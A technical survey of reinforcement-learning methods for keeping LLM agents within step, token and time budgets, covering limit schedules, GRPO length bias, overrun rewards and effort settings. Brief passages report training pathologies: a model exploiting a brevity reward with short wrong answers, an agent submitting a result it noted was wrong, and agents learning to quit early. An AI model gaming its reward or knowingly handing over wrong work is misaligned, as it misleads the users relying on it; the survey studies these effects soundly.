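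Shen and colleagues therefore raised the limit during training. They compared two schedules, where *i* is the number of the training round and no limit goes above 30:

$$\text{additive: } h_i = \min(10 + i,\ 30) \qquad\qquad \text{multiplicative: } h_i = \min(10 \times i,\ 30)$$

After ten rounds, the multiplicative schedule reached a success rate of 32.25% on WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, and the additive one reached 29.5%. The difference is less than two of the 62 test tasks. The multiplicative schedule had also reached a limit of 30 by the third round, while the additive one had only reached 20 by the tenth. Any advantage could therefore come from the shape of the schedule or from more training with long runs.

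The larger experiments trained the model Gemma 3 12B with the multiplicative schedule, using 128,000 generated tasks for WebVoyager, a benchmark of real websites, and 11,000 for WebArena. The table gives success rates on 427 WebVoyager and 812 WebArena test tasks.

| Step limit in training | WebVoyager | WebArena |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Fixed at 10 | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| Fixed at 30 | 45.2% | 19.0% |
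| Rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

With a fixed limit of 10 steps, the agent's runs got steadily shorter during training. With a fixed limit of 30, they quickly grew longer as the agent explored without direction. With the rising limit, they shortened at first, then lengthened again once the limit reached 30. By then the agent was backtracking and starting new searches more often, and reasoning less at each step.

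The longer runs didn't help on every site. The agent with the rising limit scored 48.3% on WebVoyager's Amazon tasks and 45.2% on its GitHub tasks, while the agent with a fixed limit of 10 scored 74.1% and 70.9%. Shen and colleagues saw the rising-limit agent run outside searches when the site's own filters would have worked. In one run, it noted that a project was from 2021, not 2022 as the task required, but submitted it anyway.

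Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Elastic Horizon*, set the limit from the agent's results instead of a fixed schedule. A run that reaches the limit *K* without finishing scores zero. After each training step, the program takes the 90th percentile of the lengths of recent successful runs, *P*₉₀, adds 10 steps of headroom and moves the limit a tenth of the way towards the result:

$$K_{\text{new}} = 0.9\,K + 0.1\,(P_{90} + 10)$$

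The limit can fall as well as rise. For example, if the limit is 50 and nine out of ten successful runs take at most 22 steps, the next limit is 48.2, and it eventually settles at 32 if the lengths of successful runs don't change. The table compares average success rates for models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, and BFCL, a test of tool calls.

| Step limit in training | AppWorld, 7B | BFCL, 7B | AppWorld, 14B | BFCL, 14B |
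|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 15 | 21.5% | 66.9% | 56.6% | 68.8% |
| Fixed at 50 | 31.1% | 60.4% | 65.8% | 64.1% |
| Shen and colleagues' method, 15 to 50 | 37.3% | 55.8% | 60.1% | 70.5% |
| Linear rise, 10 to 50 | 36.2% | 69.1% | 67.5% | 70.2% |
| *Elastic Horizon* | 39.5% | 71.6% | 77.9% | 73.6% |

*Elastic Horizon* did best in all four columns. During the most resource-intensive part of training on AppWorld, it used 25% fewer tokens per training step than training with the fixed limit of 50. The results for the other schedules are mixed. Shen and colleagues' method scored below both fixed limits on BFCL with the smaller model, so a rising limit isn't reliably better than a fixed one.

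The study also trained separate models with fixed limits from 10 to 80 steps. Raising the limit stopped helping at about 30 steps on AppWorld and 20 on BFCL. In these runs, the smaller model did as well on BFCL with a limit of 50 as with 20, but in the table, training with a limit of 50 was unstable and led to a lower score than a limit of 15. This suggests that results vary considerably between training runs, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

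For very long tasks, developers may have to start with a low limit because full runs take too long. *KLong* (2026) raises its time limit in stages because some tasks take more than 12 hours. Zarov and colleagues started at two hours and reached just over five after 200 training steps. Throughout training, their agents improved on tests that allowed 12 hours, so the shorter limits didn't stop them from getting better at longer work. The researchers didn't test a fixed limit for comparison.

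A higher limit can also bring back wasted steps. When *BranPO* (2026) raised a search agent's limit to eight interactions, the number of searches grew rapidly unless training excluded redundant steps from the update.

### The length bias in GRPO

Even when truncated runs count as failures, GRPO weakens the penalty on them by averaging over each rollout's length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and removed it in Dr. GRPO by dividing by a constant instead:

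$$\text{GRPO: } \frac{A_i}{|o_i|} \text{ per token} \qquad\qquad \text{Dr. GRPO: } \frac{A_i}{L} \text{ per token}$$

Here *A_i* is the advantage of rollout *i* (which Dr. GRPO does not divide by σ), |*o_i*| is the rollout's length in tokens, and *L* is the constant, such as the maximum length.

GRPO divides each rollout's loss by its length, so among correct rollouts it gives short ones more weight per token and favours brevity. When a token limit applies, truncated rollouts are the longest failures, so each decision to keep going is penalised least in them. Dividing by a constant instead makes that penalty the same in long and short failures.

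The experiment trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on mathematics questions. Answers got longer with both methods while the reward was rising. With GRPO they kept growing after the gains had slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On test questions, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter. Some of the growth came from the formula, though developers had often read longer answers as a sign that a model was learning to reason more carefully. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found the same division in all five open-source PPO implementations it checked, so the bias wasn't confined to GRPO.

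Two other studies are consistent with this account. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that wrong answers tended to be longer than correct ones after training with GRPO's averaging, although hard questions would produce some of that difference under any method. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model trained on both correct and incorrect answers wrote more than a model trained only on correct ones, which suggests that the way training treats failures contributes to the extra length.

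*Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that length bias is fairly small in GRPO because the contributions of correct and wrong answers usually balance. It found a larger bias in GSPO, a related method. It also argues that a model that is mostly right learns to write less, while one that is mostly wrong learns to write more. For agents, this would make the bias worst on hard tasks, where runs are already most likely to reach the limit.

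These experiments measured single answers, mostly to mathematics questions, and none isolated the effect in agents that use tools. *DeepSWE* adopted the correction, dividing by the maximum context length, but it also made six other changes to GRPO, so the agent's results don't show how much the correction contributed.

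## Rewards that penalise overspending

A training program can let a run continue past its budget and lower the reward for overspending, instead of cutting the run off. Training then includes what happens after the budget runs out, and the developer decides how heavily to penalise an overrun relative to a failed task. Lamb and colleagues, at Apple and the University of Oxford, tested this in October 2026 by training the same agents with ten different rewards. Several of those rewards were based on methods for shortening a single answer.

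### From shorter answers to budgets

Besides filtering out truncated answers, *DAPO* offers a milder treatment, which subtracts a penalty as an answer nears the maximum length:

$$\text{penalty} = \begin{cases} 0 & \ell \le L_{\max} - L_s \\ \dfrac{\ell - (L_{\max} - L_s)}{L_s} & L_{\max} - L_s < \ell \le L_{\max} \\ 1 & \ell > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

Here ℓ is the length of the answer, *L*_max the maximum length and *L_s* the width of the zone in which the penalty grows. With a maximum of 20,000 tokens and a zone of 4,000, the penalty starts at 16,000 tokens and reaches 0.5 at 18,000 and 1 at 20,000. *DAPO* gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a correct answer that uses all 20,000 tokens scores 0.

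A token maximum that stays the same throughout training gives the model no reason to learn to adjust to different limits. L1 (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) puts a different token target in each prompt and makes the reward depend on it. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training a Korean language model with both versions of L1. The developers added "Think for maximum N tokens" to the prompt, with N between 1,024 and 16,384. For about 300 training steps they used the first version, which penalises answers that miss the target in either direction. For about 100 more they used the second, which encourages the model to use fewer tokens than the maximum where it can.

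Other rewards set no target and instead compare answers within a group. The reward used to train Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5 favours shorter answers even when they are wrong. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that a model could exploit this by writing short answers just to earn the reward. It recommends rewarding brevity only in correct answers, which kept accuracy higher.

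Discounting also favours short solutions without rewarding short failures. If the reward for succeeding at step *T* is 0.99^*T*, a 4-step solution scores 0.96 and a 40-step solution scores 0.67, while a failure scores 0 at any length. But the incentive to finish early is the same whether the user allows 10 steps or 100. Lamb and colleagues don't discount, so in their experiments any pressure to finish comes from the budget.

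### Training with a stated budget

An agent has to spread one budget over many steps, and the budget may not be in tokens. Lamb and colleagues trained Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters on AppWorld, where the agent writes Python code that calls simulated apps, and on BabyAI, where it moves through a grid and sees only the 7 × 7 squares in front of it. The budget limited steps, app calls or generated tokens on AppWorld, and turns on BabyAI. They did a separate training run for each combination of model, environment and resource, and mixed six budgets in each run.

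The six AppWorld budgets run from the 1st to the 90th percentile of what an agent used after training on task success alone. For the larger model with a step budget, they are 10, 15, 18, 22, 25 and 29 steps. All eight rollouts in a group share the same task and budget, so the advantage never compares a run limited to 10 steps with one allowed 29.

The prompt gives the total budget and advice on saving it. With a step budget, the advice is to put several app calls into one block of code, because a block counts as one step however many calls it contains. With a call budget, grouping calls saves nothing, so the advice is to avoid unnecessary ones, such as looking up the same documentation twice. With a token budget, the agent must start each step by stating how many tokens it will use. After every step, the harness shows the agent how much of the budget remains, as the Budget Tracker does, and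 once the budget is gone it reports the size of the overrun.

### Ten ways to score an overrun

Let *R* be 1 if the run solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, and let *u* be the amount used divided by the budget, so *u* is above 1 when the run exceeds the budget. Lamb and colleagues use these symbols.

| Reward | Score for the run |
|---|---|
| Trunc | *R*, with the run halted before any action that would exceed the budget |
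| Gate | *R* if *u* ≤ 1, otherwise 0 |
| Gate-Neg | *R* if *u* ≤ 1, otherwise −1 |
| Linear-Cost | *R* − min(1, *u*/2) |
| Sigmoid | *R* − σ(2(*u* − 1)) |
| Sigmoid-Gate | *R* + 1 − 2σ(2 max(0, *u* − 1)) |
| Linear-Mag | *R* − ½ min(1, max(0, *u* − 1)) |
| Exp-Mag | *R* × e^(−2 max(0, *u* − 1)) |
| Rate | *R* if *u* ≤ 1, otherwise *R* − Λ |
| Dual | *R* if *u* ≤ 1, otherwise *R* − Λ − ½ min(1, *u* − 1) |

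In this table, σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and Λ is a penalty weight that the training program adjusts as it runs. Trunc, Gate and Gate-Neg act only at the budget. Linear-Cost and Sigmoid penalise every step, including those within budget. Sigmoid-Gate, Linear-Mag and Exp-Mag penalise only runs that exceed the budget, according to the size of the overrun. Linear-Mag is *DAPO*'s penalty applied over a zone from the budget to twice the budget, and halved because *R* runs from 0 to 1 instead of −1 to +1.

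Suppose the budget is 20 steps and a group has four rollouts. Two succeed, in 15 and 26 steps, and two fail, after 12 and 30. The table gives each rollout's advantage, which is its score minus the group's average. Rate and Dual use the highest allowed value of Λ.

| Reward | Success in 15 | Success in 26 | Failure in 12 | Failure in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success alone | +0.50 | +0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
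| Trunc or Gate | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Gate-Neg | +1.25 | −0.75 | +0.25 | −0.75 |
| Linear-Cost | +0.64 | +0.37 | −0.28 | −0.73 |
| Sigmoid | +0.64 | +0.37 | −0.29 | −0.71 |
| Sigmoid-Gate | +0.69 | +0.40 | −0.31 | −0.77 |
| Linear-Mag | +0.60 | +0.45 | −0.40 | −0.65 |
| Exp-Mag | +0.61 | +0.16 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| Rate | +1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −1.00 |
| Dual | +0.85 | +0.20 | −0.15 | −0.90 |

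When the reward depends only on task success, training reinforces the 26-step solution as strongly as the 15-step one. Gate counts the late solution as a failure. Gate-Neg ranks it below the 12-step failure, which gets a positive advantage, so training makes the agent more likely to fail in few steps. The training program also limits examples with negative advantages to a quarter of each batch, which gives the 12-step failure more relative weight.

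Trunc and Gate produce the same advantages in this group but train on different steps. Under Gate, the penalty on the two overspending runs also covers what the agent did after step 20. Trunc never generates those steps, which saves computing power but gives the agent no experience of being over budget.

### Prices that adjust to the overspending

The price Λ in Rate and Dual depends on how often the agent overspends. Each budget *b* has its own price, and after every training update the program changes it according to *p_b*, the share of the latest runs at that budget that overspent:

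$$\Lambda_b \leftarrow \min\left(\Lambda_{\max},\ \max\left(0,\ \Lambda_b + \eta\,(p_b - 0.05)\right)\right)$$

Dual's target is for 5% of runs at each budget to overspend. For the larger model, the step size η is 0.06. If every run at a budget overspends, the penalty weight for that budget rises by 0.057 per update, so it goes from zero to its maximum of 0.5 in nine updates. If no run overspends, the weight falls by only 0.003 per update. Training lasted 120 updates, too few for a weight at its maximum to return to zero.

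Setting a separate penalty for each budget keeps the agent from offsetting overspending on tight budgets by staying within loose ones. With a single target for all six budgets, the agent could overspend in 30% of runs at the tightest budget and never at the other five, and its average overspending rate would still be 5%.

Rate applies the same penalty to an overrun of one step as to an overrun of twenty, which is a problem early in training. If four runs fail after 22, 26, 30 and 38 steps on a budget of 20, Rate gives them all the same score, so the agent learns nothing from the group. Dual also subtracts Linear-Mag's penalty, so the advantages range from +0.175 for the shortest run to −0.225 for the longest, and the agent can start learning to use fewer steps before it has ever stayed within budget. The limits on Λ, 1 for Rate and 0.5 for Dual, ensure that a success over budget never scores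 below a failure within budget.

### Which rewards worked

The untrained models often failed to solve tasks within budget, even though they were told what the budget was. With 36 steps, more than any budget used in training, the larger model solved 37% of the AppWorld tasks within budget and the smaller one solved 19%. With token budgets, the larger model stayed within the limit in fewer than half of its runs. Training on task success alone helped, but those agents still often exceeded their budgets, although they received the same budget messages as the others.

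Lamb and colleagues compared the ten rewards by measuring, at each budget, how far each one's within-budget success fell below the best achieved by any of them. The table shows the average shortfall across eight settings (two models, each with three kinds of budget on AppWorld and one on BabyAI).

| Reward | Average shortfall (points) | Budgets where it came within 2 points of the best | Budgets where it was the best |
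|---|---|---|---|
| Dual | 2.92 | 38.8% | 10.8% |
| Gate | 3.33 | 39.8% | 12.4% |
| Linear-Cost | 3.75 | 39.3% | 11.6% |
| Sigmoid-Gate | 3.82 | 36.9% | 20.1% |
| Sigmoid | 4.31 | 39.2% | 14.0% |
| Exp-Mag | 4.32 | 22.9% | 7.8% |
| Gate-Neg | 6.00 | 26.0% | 16.1% |
| Rate | 7.46 | 26.0% | 3.1% |
| Trunc | 7.56 | 20.5% | 6.6% |
| Linear-Mag | 14.01 | 6.5% | 3.1% |

Most of these figures come from one training run per reward and setting, and results vary between runs. When Lamb and colleagues trained the larger model three times with Linear-Mag and a step budget, within-budget success differed by around ten points between runs at intermediate budgets, compared with a few points for Sigmoid-Gate. Averaging over eight settings reduces some of this noise, but the 0.4-point difference between Dual and Gate could easily be chance. The top six rewards are within 1.4 points of one another. Gate is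 by far the simplest of them and has no penalty rate or slope to tune, so it is a sensible first choice.

The gap between Linear-Mag and the leaders is more believable. In the repeated runs, Sigmoid-Gate generally stayed ahead of Linear-Mag at tight and intermediate budgets. Sigmoid-Gate's penalty grows twice as fast just past the budget, and a success 30% over budget loses 0.29, compared with 0.15 under Linear-Mag. Linear-Mag may penalise overspending too lightly for a measure that gives late successes no credit.

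Gate also beat Trunc by 4.2 points, which supports letting training runs continue past the budget. Lamb and colleagues attribute the difference to the extra steps that Gate trains on, though they didn't test this separately. A developer short of computing power might still choose Trunc, since it generates less text per run.

Gate-Neg generally had the best compliance, but no reward achieved perfect compliance at every budget, so enforcing a strict limit still requires a hard cap. When agents trained with Gate or Gate-Neg exceeded the budget, they did so by comparatively little, even though neither reward penalises large overruns more than small ones.

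### What the agents learned to do

Under a step budget, agents trained with Gate, Sigmoid-Gate or Dual did more in each step when they had fewer steps. The larger model made about 1.9 app calls per step with a budget of 10 steps, and 1.5 or 1.6 with a budget of 32. After training on task success alone, it made about one call per step at every budget. At 15 steps, that was fewer than the untrained model's 1.45, perhaps because its reward gave it no reason to save steps. These averages include only runs that ended within budget.

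In one BabyAI run with a budget of seven turns, the agent sent the seven moves that led to the second door in a single turn and finished the task in four turns. Packing moves together is risky because the agent doesn't see the grid again until all of them are done, and one unrecognised move cancels the whole turn.

The agents also used more steps and tokens on harder tasks and when the budget was larger. The number of app calls depended mostly on task difficulty and changed little with the budget. A task may need a certain number of calls however the agent arranges its work, but the agent can often use fewer steps by batching and fewer tokens by reasoning less.

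The agents' learned behaviour carried over to step and call budgets outside the training range, and to harder AppWorld tasks with unfamiliar apps. Lamb and colleagues also tested the agents without further training on ASTRA, a set of 3,116 personal-assistant tasks involving email, calendars and contacts, with budgets from 2 to 14 steps. Agents trained with the better rewards again succeeded within budget more often, and complied with their budgets better, than untrained agents or those trained on task success alone. ASTRA's tools were new to the agents, but the agents called them through Python code, as on AppWorld, so the test was easier than a move to a completely different harness.

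The experiments leave out some conditions that matter in practice. Both models are small and from the same family, and each response had at most 768 tokens for reasoning. The environments are simulated. Each agent handled one kind of budget that never changed during the run, while a user may care about both money and time. Lamb and colleagues also didn't train without the advice in the prompt, so the batching may depend on the instruction to batch.

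### Effort levels in commercial models

Most large commercial models offer an effort setting, which influences how much the model does but does not fix the number of tokens it uses. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has three effort levels. At launch it used the highest by default, and Moonshot AI announced in *Kimi K3* (2026) that it would add the low and high levels later.

According to Lamb and colleagues, Moonshot AI trained a separate expert model for each effort level with a reward that drops in a single step, and they cite K3 as the source of Gate-Neg. *Kimi K3*, Diogenes / Oratis's study notes on Moonshot AI's technical report, lists nine experts, one for each combination of domain and effort level. Moonshot AI then trained one model to imitate all nine. Arxiviq's *Kimi K3* explains that this model's reward came from the expert for the relevant domain and effort level.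 No expert has to adapt to several levels, but adding a level means training more experts.

DeepSeek trained a single model on a scale from 1 to 100. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system prompt states an effort level *b* and the reward loses an amount that depends on it:

$$\text{deduction} = \min\left(C_{\max},\ k(b)\,\frac{\ell}{L}\right) \qquad\qquad k(b) = k_0\, e^{-(b - b_{\min})/\tau}$$

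Here ℓ is the number of reasoning tokens, *L* is a reference length and *C*_max is the largest possible deduction. *k*₀ is the penalty rate at *b*_min, the lowest effort level in training, and τ sets how fast that rate falls as effort increases. If τ were 25, raising the effort level from 50 to 75 would cut the penalty per token to 37% of its previous value. As in Lamb and colleagues' training, the program compares only responses to the same prompt at the same effort level.

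A model maximising this reward should keep reasoning until one more token adds less to its chance of success than it takes off the reward. If that gain shrinks exponentially as the reasoning grows, a per-token penalty that falls exponentially with effort makes the best length increase by the same amount for each extra point of effort. DeepSeek offers this as a rough motivation for the exponential, because real tasks don't follow the curve exactly. Once the deduction reaches its maximum, further tokens don't reduce the reward any more.

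Raising the effort from 25 to 100 increased output tokens roughly 2.5 times. It also raised the model's scores on two coding benchmarks by 8.2 points each, to 74.2% on DeepSWE v1.1 and 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Settings between 60 and 80 achieved most of that gain with less than half the tokens used at 100. The last step up to 100 made agent runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for little improvement. DeepSeek's three public levels correspond to 50, 75 and 100, so the middle one is probably the best starting point for developers whose tasks resemble these benchmarks.

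The effort setting controls length more reliably than success. DeepSeek ran two coding benchmarks in three harnesses, and higher effort produced longer runs in all six combinations. Success rose overall, but in most combinations it levelled off or dipped at some intermediate settings.

An effort instruction may do little unless the training reward depends on it. *e1* (2025) trained one model with a reward that depended on the stated effort and another with a small fixed penalty per token. Changing the effort setting changed the length and accuracy of the first model's answers but had no effect on the second's. Lamb and colleagues similarly found that agents trained on task success alone mostly ignored the stated budget.

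DeepSeek also penalises elapsed time when it trains teams of agents. It estimates this time from the longest chain of work in which each part has to wait for the one before. If two agents work side by side for ten minutes and a third then needs five minutes to combine the results, the chain is 15 minutes long, although the agents did 25 minutes of work in total. The calculation uses fixed rates for processing tokens, so a busy server has less effect on the reward. On a subset of ProgramBench, teams had passed almost all the hidden tests after eight hours in 30.0% of runs, compared with 20.4% for single agents. That comparison doesn't show what the time penalty contributed, because the reward also included a bonus for working together.

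### Do these penalties make agents stop too soon?

A reward that penalises every step can make giving up the best choice even when the agent has budget left. With a budget of 20 steps, Linear-Cost subtracts 0.025 per step, so ten more steps are worthwhile only if they raise the chance of success by more than 25 percentage points. In the earlier example, where a solution was worth $5 and ten steps cost 20 cents, the threshold was 4 percentage points. An agent that maximised Linear-Cost's reward would therefore abandon many runs that its user would want it to continue.

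Gate has the opposite effect. It gives no reward for unused budget, so the agent maximises its reward by continuing as long as it has any chance of success within the budget, even when it would be better to save the money.

With Gate-Neg, the decision depends on the risk of an overrun. Let *p* be the chance of succeeding within the budget if the agent continues and *q* the chance of exceeding it. Stopping now with a failure scores 0, so continuing pays only if:

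$$p > q$$

An agent with a 30% chance of finishing in time and a 40% chance of an overrun should give up. Under a step budget, it can avoid this choice by working until one step is left and using that step to end the run. Under a token budget, it can't be sure how long its next response will be, so it has to stop earlier to be safe.

Lamb and colleagues' results give some indirect evidence of this. Compliance is the share of runs that stay within budget, whether they succeed or fail. Gate-Neg generally had higher compliance than Gate, but its average within-budget success was 2.7 points lower, so more of its runs must have failed within budget. Some of these would have overspent and failed under Gate too, and stopping them early saves money, but the 2.7-point difference reflects successes that Gate achieved and Gate-Neg didn't. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the strong penalty makes the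 agent hesitate near the limit. Most settings had only one training run, so some of the difference may also be noise.

Linear-Cost came within half a point of Gate on average, so its high penalty per step did little harm in these experiments. At larger budgets, agents trained with the better rewards often had similar success rates, which also suggests that the penalties didn't make agents generally quit early. Neither result shows how often agents stopped too early. Researchers could measure this by resuming runs that failed with budget left and counting how many then succeed.

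A length penalty has also caused a collapse in another kind of model. The *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that reasons briefly before generating queries for a recommendation system. Training for quality alone raised its quality score from 65.5% to 73.2% and lengthened its typical reasoning from 52 to 62 tokens. With a length penalty that applied regardless of quality, the reasoning first shrank to 6 tokens while quality reached 72.8%. As training continued, the share of outputs with any written reasoning fell from 72.0% to 0.2%, and quality dropped to 64.8%, below where it had started. This model doesn't act in steps, so it couldn't abandon a task partway through, but the result shows that a penalty can remove unnecessary reasoning at first and useful reasoning later, which developers would miss if they checked only the first part of training.

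Zhang and colleagues describe a similar danger for their router, which chooses between a cheap and an expensive model at each step. When every run in a group fails, the cheapest failure has the highest score, and training can push the router towards always choosing the cheap model. They therefore compare each run with a reference run from before this stage of training as well as with the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \max(\bar{r},\ r_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma}$$

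Here σ is again the standard deviation of the group's rewards. On a hard task, the reference is the cheapest successful run that Zhang and colleagues found. Suppose it scored 0.8 and two new runs fail with scores of −0.1 and −0.3. If training compared these runs only with their group's average of −0.2, it would reinforce the cheaper failure for scoring above average, even though both runs are far below the reference. Zhang and colleagues also give an extra reward for solving hard tasks, to outweigh the cost of the expensive model. On tasks that neither model can solve, the reference is a run with the cheap model alone, because a cheap failure is the best available result.

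Agents can also learn to be brief without any penalty, because short runs reach the training update first, as *AgentCPM-Explore* warned. DeepSeek can discard some of these early runs to keep the model from learning to write too little. A developer whose agent stops too soon should therefore check which runs reached the training update before blaming the reward.
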